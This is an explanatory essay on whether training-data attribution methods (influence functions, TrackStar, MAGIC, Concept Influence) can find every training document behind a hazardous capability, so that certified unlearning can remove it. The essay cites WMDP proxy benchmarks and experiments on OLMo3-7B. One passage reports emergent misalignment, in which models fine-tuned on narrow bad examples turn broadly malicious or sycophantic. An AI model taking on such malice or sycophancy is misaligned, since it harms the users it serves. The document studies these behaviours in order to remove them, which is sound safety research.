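# Identifying every training document responsible for a hazardous capability

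## What does a deletion guarantee promise?

A large language model learns to produce text from a training corpus, a collection of documents that usually includes much of the public web, books, scientific papers and computer code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts those documents well. The finished model contains no index linking an ability to the documents that produced it. A capability is something a model can do across a range of tasks, such as diagnosing faults in bicycle gears, rather than a single correct answer about a derailleur. A hazardous capability is one that would help someone do serious harm, for instance with a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

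A developer who finds a hazardous capability in a finished model can train the model to refuse, filter its outputs, or try to remove the capability. Machine unlearning aims to remove it by changing the trained model so that it behaves as if certain documents had never been in its training data. The documents the developer names for deletion are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The strongest results in the field are mathematical guarantees about how well an algorithm has removed the forget set's influence. All of these guarantees assume that the forget set has already been specified. For a hazardous capability, someone must first identify the documents that belong in it, and it's far from obvious that anyone can find them all.

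### Testing for a skill nobody wants to publish

Researchers can't publish a test of weapons-building knowledge without teaching the subject, so they use proxy benchmarks, which test related but less dangerous knowledge. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its multiple-choice questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material. The published version has 3,668 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later unlearning paper that uses the benchmark, counts about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

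A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, but only for answering questions, not for carrying out a long task.

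WMDP also comes with forget corpora, which researchers have since used to build filters for training data as well. For biology, Li and colleagues took papers they had used to generate the questions, all from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub by keyword, had a language model grade each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those that scored 9 or more. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page, where anyone can find the data, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget corpus and about 1,000 in the cybersecurity one.

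These corpora came from the questions and from keywords, not from tracing a model's ability back to its training data. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers who work on large pretrained models typically don't know which training examples produced which behaviour, and that the forget sets they use may not have been in the training data. Li and colleagues had a different aim, which was to remove a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge using limited samples of it. In a preprint of the work, their method cut the biology score of a small model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. It also cut the model's score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, while its college biology score barely changed.

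A deletion guarantee is about how a model compares with one retrained without the documents, and the experiment did not include that comparison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore class WMDP as a test of capability suppression. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of data.

### The definition

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced the guarantee for the removal of a single training example. The version now in use covers whole sets. Write $D$ for the training corpus, $F$ for the forget set and $D \setminus F$ for the retain set, that is, $D$ with $F$ taken out. Let $U$ be the model that comes out of the unlearning algorithm and $R$ a model retrained from scratch on $D \setminus F$. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every corpus $D$, every forget set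 $F$ inside it and every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in T] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[R \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in T] + \delta$$

The definition uses probabilities because training is random. Starting weights and document order vary from run to run, so the same corpus yields a distribution of slightly different models, and the definition compares two such distributions. $T$ can be any collection of models, such as all those that pass a certain exam. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is a multiplicative margin. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so the two probabilities may differ by roughly a tenth. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as a bound on the probability that the multiplicative margin fails.

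As a hypothetical example, if 20 per cent of retrained models land in $T$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, then between about 17 and 23 per cent of unlearned models must land there too. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch achieves this trivially, but it requires a whole new training run.

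Definitions differ on what $R$ has to be. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one from the original training algorithm. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) allows any reference algorithm that has no access to the forget set. This looser definition still rules out leftover traces of $F$, but Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) note in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that an algorithm can satisfy a definition of this kind by ignoring its inputs and always outputting the same useless model. They exclude such algorithms by also requiring that an empty deletion request leave the model nearly unchanged.

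Few methods have such a certificate. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certified methods need a convex loss, meaning an error surface shaped like a single bowl, and that only a handful of recent ones work without it. Large language models don't have a convex loss. Even if every developer could get $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ down to zero, the problem with the list would remain.

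The forget set $F$ enters the definition only as an input to the unlearning algorithm and as the data left out of the retraining run. No step compares $F$ with what the model can do. The guarantee is mathematically strong because it holds for every forget set, but that includes a list of unrelated documents and an empty list as well as a perfect one. For an empty list, it guarantees that the model closely resembles one trained on everything.

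Audits are a good way to catch an unlearning algorithm that fails to delete the listed documents, but they don't test whether the list is complete. Sarmasarkar and colleagues randomly choose which batches of data to include in the training run as its forget set, train the model, run the unlearning algorithm, and then try to guess from the resulting model which batches were included. Guesses better than chance give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. In tests on a set of labelled images and on Shakespeare's text, the bounds were very small for certified methods but often above 50 or 60 for common uncertified ones. At $\varepsilon = 50$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too large to constrain anything.

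### Nine hundred documents out of a thousand

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that explain, in different words, how to mend a punctured bicycle tyre, and nothing else on the subject. A developer who wants to remove this skill from a model finds 900 of them, puts those in the forget set, and retrains from scratch on the rest of the corpus. Retraining from scratch is the most faithful form of deletion, but the new model has still trained on the other 100 documents. If those are enough to learn from, it can still explain how to mend a puncture, even though the deletion guarantee holds exactly for the 900 that were removed.

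Only experiments can show whether 100 documents are enough to teach the skill. If they are, a certified shortcut can't do much better than retraining, because the definition limits how far unlearned models can differ from retrained ones in either direction. Let $T$ be the set of models that fail a puncture-mending test, and suppose 2 per cent of retrained models fail it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, at most $1.105 \times 0.02 + 0.01$, or about 3.2 per cent, of unlearned models may fail, so at least about 96.8 per cent must pass. An algorithm that removed the skill when asked to delete only those 900 documents would therefore violate its certificate.

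Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the same situation with shapes. A model has learned from a dataset with many circles and few stars, and the forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect deletion, the model still recognises the circles because it can learn about them from those that remain, but it no longer recognises the deleted star. They call this kind of deletion "untraining" and contrast it with the more ambitious goal of matching a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour. The two goals coincide when the forget set equals $S^{\text{full}}$, the complete set of such examples. They concede that specifying this complete set may be impossible in practice.

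The shapes are only an illustration, but DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), provides a measurement. It contains profiles of 120 invented professors, with 20 facts about each, written up as five long documents in different styles, including an interview, a feature story and a listicle. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and the other sixty are divided among the documents, twelve in each. The researchers further trained an existing model, LLaMA-3-8B, on all five documents, then made a second version trained on only four, with the fifth as the forget set. Scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

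| Knowledge tested | Trained on all five documents | Retrained without the forget document |
|---|---|---|
| Found only in the forget document | 83.8 | 5.2 |
| Found in all five documents | 98.6 | 98.3 |

Deletion removed almost everything that only the forget document contained, but almost nothing that the other four also contained. Jeung and colleagues count the second row as a success because their concern is copyright, and a newspaper that withdraws its report of an earthquake has no claim on the fact that the earthquake happened. For a developer trying to remove a dangerous skill, the same 98.3 would be a failure. However, DUSK makes it easy for knowledge to survive, because it leaves four of the five sources in place, while the puncture example leaves only a tenth. It also tests facts, not skills.

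Unlike retraining, the nine approximate unlearning methods that Jeung and colleagues tried lowered scores on the shared knowledge, to between 33.5 and 74.0, and still left scores on the unique knowledge at between 24.3 and 55.1. A safety team might welcome the drop in shared knowledge, but a certificate would not guarantee it, because the standard for certification is the retrained model, which still has that knowledge.

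### Recall and precision

Two measures from the study of search engines describe how good a forget set is. Let $G$ be the set of documents truly responsible for the capability. Recall is the share of $G$ that the list contains, and precision is the share of the list that belongs to $G$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|F|}$$

The list in the puncture example has a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 100 per cent. If the developer adds 300 documents about wheel alignment as a precaution, recall stays at 90 per cent and precision falls to 900 out of 1,200, or 75 per cent. The same list can also be complete for one piece of knowledge and badly incomplete for another. In DUSK, a forget set of one document has a recall of 100 per cent for the facts unique to that document and 20 per cent for those it shares with other documents.

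Listing the entire corpus gives perfect recall, but deleting everything on that list would leave nothing to train the model on. Low precision removes useful knowledge that lies near the target. The fall in Zephyr-7B's virology score gives an idea of this kind of loss, although Li and colleagues attribute it partly to their use of Wikipedia text as a stand-in for a retain set. A developer can estimate precision by examining a sample of the list, but recall is harder to check because it depends on documents that the search missed, in a corpus far too large to read. Both formulas also require a single set $G$ to compare with, when several different sets might serve.

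### Who names the documents?

The definition makes more sense in its original setting, which for Guo and colleagues is a data owner asking for their data to be removed. Much of the early work responds to privacy law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) makes the requester a formal part of the model. In each round, the requester picks a training record and the algorithm deletes it. The paper's examples include a woman who sees a chatbot reproduce her personal details and asks for her data to be removed, and a guild of romance novelists that votes to withdraw all its members' books. Requesters differ in their motives and in how much they coordinate, but every request is ultimately to delete particular records.

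Here the guarantee matches the request fairly well. If the woman's address also appears on someone else's web page, a model retrained without her records might still reproduce it, and she may not be satisfied, but the developer has carried out the request.

A request to delete a skill specifies an outcome but not which records to remove. Someone first has to decide what the skill includes, which Yoon and colleagues regard as a policy decision. In their example, a request to forget the novelist Stephen King could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions. For a weapons-related skill, the request might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of general chemistry as well. Someone then has to find the documents from which the model learned the skill. Triantafillou and colleagues doubt that every capability can be traced to such documents.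 Their example is edge detection, the ability to pick out outlines in an image, which a model may learn from many different training examples with no natural subset to remove.

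## How is a document's influence on a capability estimated?

A developer with unlimited computing power could test each document in the corpus by removing it, retraining the model, and checking whether the new model is worse than the old one at diagnosing gear faults. If it is, the document contributed to the skill. The developer would put the document back before testing the next one.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on attribution for image generators, describes this leave-one-out retraining as exact but computationally prohibitive for large models. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corpus behind OLMo3-7B, an openly published language model with about 7 billion weights, contains about 1.26 billion distinct documents. Leaving out each document once would take about 1.26 billion training runs. A developer would need even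 more in practice, because training is random and detecting one document's effect requires averaging over several runs.

Training-data attribution methods estimate the results of these experiments without running them. Most derive from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

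### The influence function

Suppose the corpus has $n$ documents $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $L(z, \theta)$ for its loss on document $z$, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible. The derivation that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Concept Influence* begins by giving one document $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

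$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

In the ordinary average each document has weight $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether.

At the bottom of a valley the ground is level. In the same way, the gradient of the loss, which gives its slope with respect to every weight, must be zero at the minimum:

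$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

This has to stay true as $\varepsilon$ changes, so the weights must move to keep it true. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

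Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts a push from one document into a movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very small where it curves sharply.

The last step connects the weights to something the model does. A query $q$ is a test item, such as a question about a slipping chain together with its correct answer. The chain rule gives the change in the query's loss, and putting in $\varepsilon = -1/n$ turns it into a prediction about removal:

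$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The query gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to change the answer. The document gradient is the direction in which training on the document moves them. The influence score measures how closely the two align after the inverse Hessian corrects for curvature. With this sign convention, a positive score means the document helped, since removing it would raise the loss.

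A model with a single weight illustrates how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the "documents" are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model learns the number that minimises half the average squared error. It learns the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the document 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the weight by $-3/4$, to 2.25. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, a shift of $-1$. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size of the shift by a quarter, because it extrapolates linearly from $\varepsilon = 0$ and the removal isn't infinitesimal. With a thousand numbers averaging 3, removing a 6 would shift the mean by $-0.003003$, and the formula predicts $-0.003$.

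The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model that has converged to its one minimum. A language model meets neither condition, and its Hessian may have no inverse, so practitioners usually add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting it (Kowal and colleagues add 0.001). The Hessian is also very large, with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the inverse intractable at the scale it studies and instead retrieves the training passages whose internal representations most resemble the output's. The paper acknowledges that this is a proxy and not a causal account.

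### EK-FAC, TRAK, TrackStar and MAGIC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the formula but simplifies the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and describes the curvature within each layer with two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients coming back. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block of the Hessian has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while the two small matrices together have about 34 million. A correction step then re-estimates the curvature along the main directions. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models.

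The size of the document gradients is a second problem. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. At two bytes an entry, storing the gradients of 1.26 billion documents for a 7-billion-weight model would take around 18 exabytes. If they aren't stored, every new query requires computing them all again. TRAK compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This produces a short list of numbers that roughly preserves how closely any two gradients align, and the curvature matrix for these lists is small enough to invert. TRAK also averages over several trained models or checkpoints (saved copies of a model), which takes more computation but makes the scores more stable.

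TrackStar also uses random projection, and it rescales all gradients to the same length before comparing them. Without rescaling, long or odd documents with very large gradients could fill the top of every ranking. Matlin and colleagues ran a version that represents a document's gradient at each weight matrix with 256 numbers. It replaces the inverse Hessian with a correction for curvature, which they estimated partly from 100,000 random training documents. Because of the rescaling, TrackStar scores can rank documents but can't estimate how much removing one would change the loss.

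EK-FAC and TrackStar estimate influence from the finished model and ignore the path training took to reach it. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead works backwards through the training updates, each of which used a batch of documents. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights. At each update, it records how much each document in the batch affected that loss, then computes the gradient with respect to the weights one update earlier. Summing a document's records gives the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to that document's weight in training, without inverting a Hessian or requiring training to have reached a minimum. The only remaining approximation is the use of this derivative to predict linearly how removing documents would change the loss. For small random removals, the predictions come very close to the results of retraining.

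Ilyas and Engstrom calculate the derivative for one particular training run. They fix the starting weights and the order of the documents, and ask how that model would have turned out with different data. They can estimate the more usual quantity, the average effect over many possible runs, by repeating the calculation with different random seeds.

MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in how the training data is weighted, and ordinary procedures often don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training fixed this, but MAGIC can't score the data used in those steps, which is a problem for anyone who needs a complete list.

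Long runs are a worse problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 86 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at every backward step, and over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4 per cent compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$. The numbers overflowed, leaving 44.7 per cent of the scores infinite or undefined. Clipping the gradient made every score finite, but the clipped scores barely agreed with the results of retraining. MAGIC worked well over stretches of 25 or 100 steps, but these are a very small part of the run.

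### From one answer to a capability

All of these methods score a document against a single query, and a capability covers a whole range of them. The usual solution is to write down many queries that exercise the capability and average the scores:

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(z, q_j)$$

where $s(z, q_j)$ is the score of document $z$ on query $q_j$. Averaging over queries is sound because the average loss on a test is itself a loss, and the derivation applies to it unchanged. (Adding up scores over documents, to predict what happens when a whole set goes, is much riskier.)

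Averaging over many queries also takes little compute. The formula is linear in the query gradient, so a developer can average the query gradients first and run the attribution once. This saves a lot of compute with MAGIC, where each query takes the compute of three to five training runs. With a separate backward pass for each query, 10,000 queries would take the compute of at least 30,000 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can score any weighted sum of queries, so the average over all 10,000 takes no more compute than a single query.

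The average doesn't show how a document's influence is spread across queries. In an invented example with three queries about bicycle gears, document X is a page about one rare derailleur, and document Y is a general guide to adjusting gears.

| | Query 1: the rare derailleur | Query 2: a slipping chain | Query 3: a stiff shifter | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document X | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
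| Document Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

X and Y have the same mean influence, but X has a much higher maximum. Ranking by the maximum would fill the list with pages that each supply one answer. Y looks more important for a developer trying to remove the skill of diagnosing gears, since deleting X would leave two of the three answers untouched. But X also belongs on a complete list, and neither ranking is a safe way to decide where that list should end.

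The tie depends on how many queries of each kind there are. If half the test queries concerned the rare derailleur, X's average would rise to 4.5 and Y's would stay at 3. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. A document scoring 6 on one query, $-6$ on another and 0 on the third averages zero, the same as a document with no influence on any query. To see such patterns, a developer needs the separate scores, which MAGIC computes with a separate pass for every query. Chen and colleagues propose two ways of estimating these scores from a limited number of passes, and test them on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

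### Choosing the queries

For the purposes of the search, the capability is whatever the queries test. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and doesn't define it. For a hazardous skill, the obvious queries are proxy questions like those in WMDP, and a search based on them would have the same gaps. A document that helped the model plan a long task, but not answer a multiple-choice question, might get an influence score close to zero.

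Wording is also a problem. Kowal and colleagues review evidence that influence methods often favour documents that share words with the query over documents that share its meaning, and that plain keyword search has matched or beaten them at finding the source of a fact. Averaging over differently worded queries should help, but not if the queries all have the same format. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the documents with the strongest positive and negative influence included worked examples laid out just like the test questions, so the scores couldn't separate learning arithmetic from learning the layout.

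The developer then has to decide what to measure on each query. People usually care about accuracy, but influence methods generally target the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), because they rely on gradients, which can't capture accuracy's sudden jumps. Suppose removing a document would lower the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.50. The loss would rise from 0.51 to 0.69, but accuracy wouldn't change unless another answer overtook the right one. So a high-scoring document may be one whose removal would make the model less confident without making it wrong.

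The loss can also respond while accuracy is still near zero. Lee and colleagues tested a larger model, with 152 million weights, on 200 arithmetic problems of a kind absent from its training data. They applied MAGIC to 100-step stretches of training, one of which began when the model could solve none of the problems. The scores from that stretch still predicted very accurately how the loss would change on retraining.

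*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* warns that near-chance accuracy limits attribution. Documents still affect the loss of a model that is guessing, perhaps by teaching it the format of the answers or the first steps of a skill. But the model doesn't yet have the skill, so the scores can't identify the documents that taught it. If only a large model has the dangerous capability, then running the attribution on a small model to save compute and applying the resulting list to the large one probably won't work.

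### A map of one model's training data

The study of OLMo3-7B by Matlin and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to trace whole capabilities through a real pretraining corpus. The model suits this purpose because its corpus, Dolma3, is public. The training mix has about 3.87 billion document slots, and removing duplicates left 1.26 billion documents.

The researchers used an existing classifier to sort about 1.10 billion documents into 576 bins, one for each pairing of 24 topics with 24 formats, such as "health, academic writing" or "travel, personal blog." They selected up to 10,000 documents from each bin, which gave them a working set of 5.68 million.

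The researchers took their queries from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two, drawn from the academic exam questions of MMLU, test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and mathematics (STEM). The researchers used 10,000 queries from SocialIQA and between about 1,200 and 3,100 from each of the others. They averaged the query gradients for each benchmark and used TrackStar to score every document in the working set. They then averaged the scores within each bin because they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret.

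Performance on SocialIQA depended on different parts of the corpus from performance on the other three benchmarks. Across the 576 bins, its pattern of influence had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other benchmark, while the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Technical documentation helped those three most. For SocialIQA, the most helpful bin by far was customer-support text about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average bin but had negative scores on the other three. These documents are short, averaging 245 words, and full of "I" and "you", so they may help with conversation more than with books. Few people compiling a list of texts about social reasoning would have thought to include them, which is a point in favour of attribution over keyword search.

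Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to check whether the influence scores were meaningful. For each topic, they made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark and, separately, 200 random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, this gave 72 paired comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy, in percentage points, the model lost after forgetting the influential documents than after forgetting the random ones. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if influence made no difference, after a correction for multiple tests.

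| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost (median) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 | about 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

The evidence is strong for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM and absent for the other two benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. The 1.6-point loss on SocialIQA shows that the scores carry real information about social reasoning, but a loss that small is far from removing the ability.

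The August 2026 revision adds two more open models, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline. Matlin and colleagues report that targeted unlearning was selective on both, but that the map of influential regions differed between corpora. A developer therefore couldn't use a map made for someone else's model.

The whole project, including sorting the corpus and running the unlearning experiments, took about 37,000 hours of computing on H200s, which are high-end AI chips. It scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents, or 0.45 per cent. Scoring the rest would require computing gradients for about 220 times as many documents.

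The 0.45 per cent is also spread unevenly across the bins. The working set includes all 436 documents in the smallest bin (social life in the format of documentation), but only 10,000 of the 44 million in the largest (academic writing on science and technology), or about one in 4,400. If the 1,000 puncture-mending documents from the earlier example were all in the largest bin, there would be roughly an 80 per cent chance that the working set contained none of them.

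This is reasonable for the study, which set out to compare regions of the corpus and needed enough documents from each, but regional averages don't identify which documents belong in a forget set. Listing every document in the bins with high averages would greatly reduce precision, because those bins also contain documents that do nothing for the capability. It could also miss a few documents that matter a great deal in bins with low averages, so it would give no assurance about recall.

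### Attributing to a concept

Kowal and colleagues try to avoid the dependence on particular test questions with a method called Concept Influence. As a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. The further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence takes such a direction $v$ and replaces the gradient of the query's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of $v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the model's activation on a test input $x$. The inverse Hessian and the document gradient remain, so a document scores highly if training on it would strengthen the concept in the model, whatever words the document uses.

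The researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (given further training) on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves much more widely. The four datasets contained slanted opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty arithmetic, each mixed half and half with benign examples. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and had another language model rate the result. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. In some cases, training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples gave a more malicious model than training on the full mixture. For sycophancy, however, a simpler method did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and the medical advice.

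Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. Two approximations, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, are faster because they drop the Hessian. Projection Difference measures how much further a training answer points along the concept direction than the model's own answer would. Vector Filter measures only how far the training example itself points in that direction. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples, excluding the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

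| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

Vector Filter, the simplest method, also did best on realistic data. Fine-tuning a base model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5 per cent of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

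It isn't clear how much of this would apply to a hazardous capability. Malice and sycophancy are dispositions, and each seems to have a usable direction. A skill such as diagnosing gear faults draws on many pieces of knowledge and may not have one. The experiments also used small fine-tuning sets, half of them bad by design, whereas a pretraining corpus might contain a few thousand relevant documents in a billion.

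Speed would still matter a lot at that scale. On the same hardware, and with documents of similar length, Vector Filter would take a little over two years to score 1.26 billion documents, while influence functions would take about 46 years. Splitting the work across a few hundred machines would cut Vector Filter's time to a few days. But Vector Filter looks for text that resembles the concept and doesn't predict what removing a document would do. On the faulty arithmetic, where nothing in the examples looks malicious, it sometimes failed entirely to pick out the harmful ones.

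## Does removing the top-ranked documents remove the capability?

In experiments so far, removing the documents with the highest influence scores has usually weakened a behaviour without eliminating it. A ranking that is accurate for one training run can also be useless for the next.

A retraining ablation tests this directly by removing the chosen documents, training a new model on the rest, and measuring what it can do. This gives better evidence than the unlearning check on OLMo3-7B because, as Matlin and colleagues acknowledge, behaviour suppressed by unlearning can come back.

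### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often check influence scores by removing a random set of documents, perhaps 1 per cent of the corpus, retraining the model, and measuring how much the loss on a test question changes. They repeat this with many random sets and predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed documents. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes. It is 1 if the predictions put the sets in the right order and close to 0 if they do no better than chance.

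Suppose a developer removes five different sets of documents from a corpus and tests each retrained model on a question about a slipping bicycle chain. The numbers are invented.

| Set removed | Predicted rise in loss | Observed rise in loss | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.06 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4 | 5 |
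| E | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 | 4 |

Write $d_i$ for the gap between the two ranks of set $i$ and $n$ for the number of sets. Four of the gaps are 1 and the other is 0, so

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

That looks good, even though the predicted rises add up to more than three times the observed ones. The LDS doesn't measure scale or whether any of the retrained models got the question wrong.

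The bigger problem for a forget set is that the removals are random. A random 1 per cent of the corpus contains about 1 per cent of the documents on bicycle gears, so every retrained model is still trained on nearly all of them, whereas a forget set is supposed to remove them all. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 on a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights when they removed 1 per cent of the data. Its predictions got worse as they removed more, up to 20 per cent, because the straight-line approximation holds only close to the full dataset. TRAK and EK-FAC often scored below 0.4 even for small removals.

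### A ranking for one training run

Lee and colleagues used the LDS to test MAGIC on a skill that a model was still learning. About half of their training data was web text. The rest was arithmetic in four families: worked examples, primitive facts (single calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176), verbal procedures and code traces. They scored the data in blocks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

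The clipped scores for the full training run of the 86-million-weight model had an LDS of 0.17 with one random seed and 0.22 with another. Each figure rests on only 12 retrained models, and neither is distinguishable from chance. For the 152-million-weight model, LDS was measured over four 100-step windows of training, with 48 retrained models per window. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one where the skill first appeared. Accuracy fell quickly as windows got longer. On the smaller model, LDS was at least 0.57 over a 100-step window and −0.08 over a 400-step window.

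Even the accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, a damping setting or the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes in the weights. The correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Correlations between different random seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5 per cent of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

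This is a serious problem for anyone drawing up a forget set. A deletion guarantee compares the unlearned model with the whole range of models that retraining could produce, so the relevant quantity is a document's average effect over many runs. Averaging scores across runs would cancel some of the noise, but if two single-run rankings correlate at 0.08, the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that each average would need about 100 runs for two averaged rankings to correlate at 0.9.

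In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied why methods that follow the path of training, such as MAGIC, make errors. They left one example out of one training update, let training continue, and compared the change in the final loss with the predicted change. They found two main sources of error, plus a small contribution from rounding and other hardware effects.

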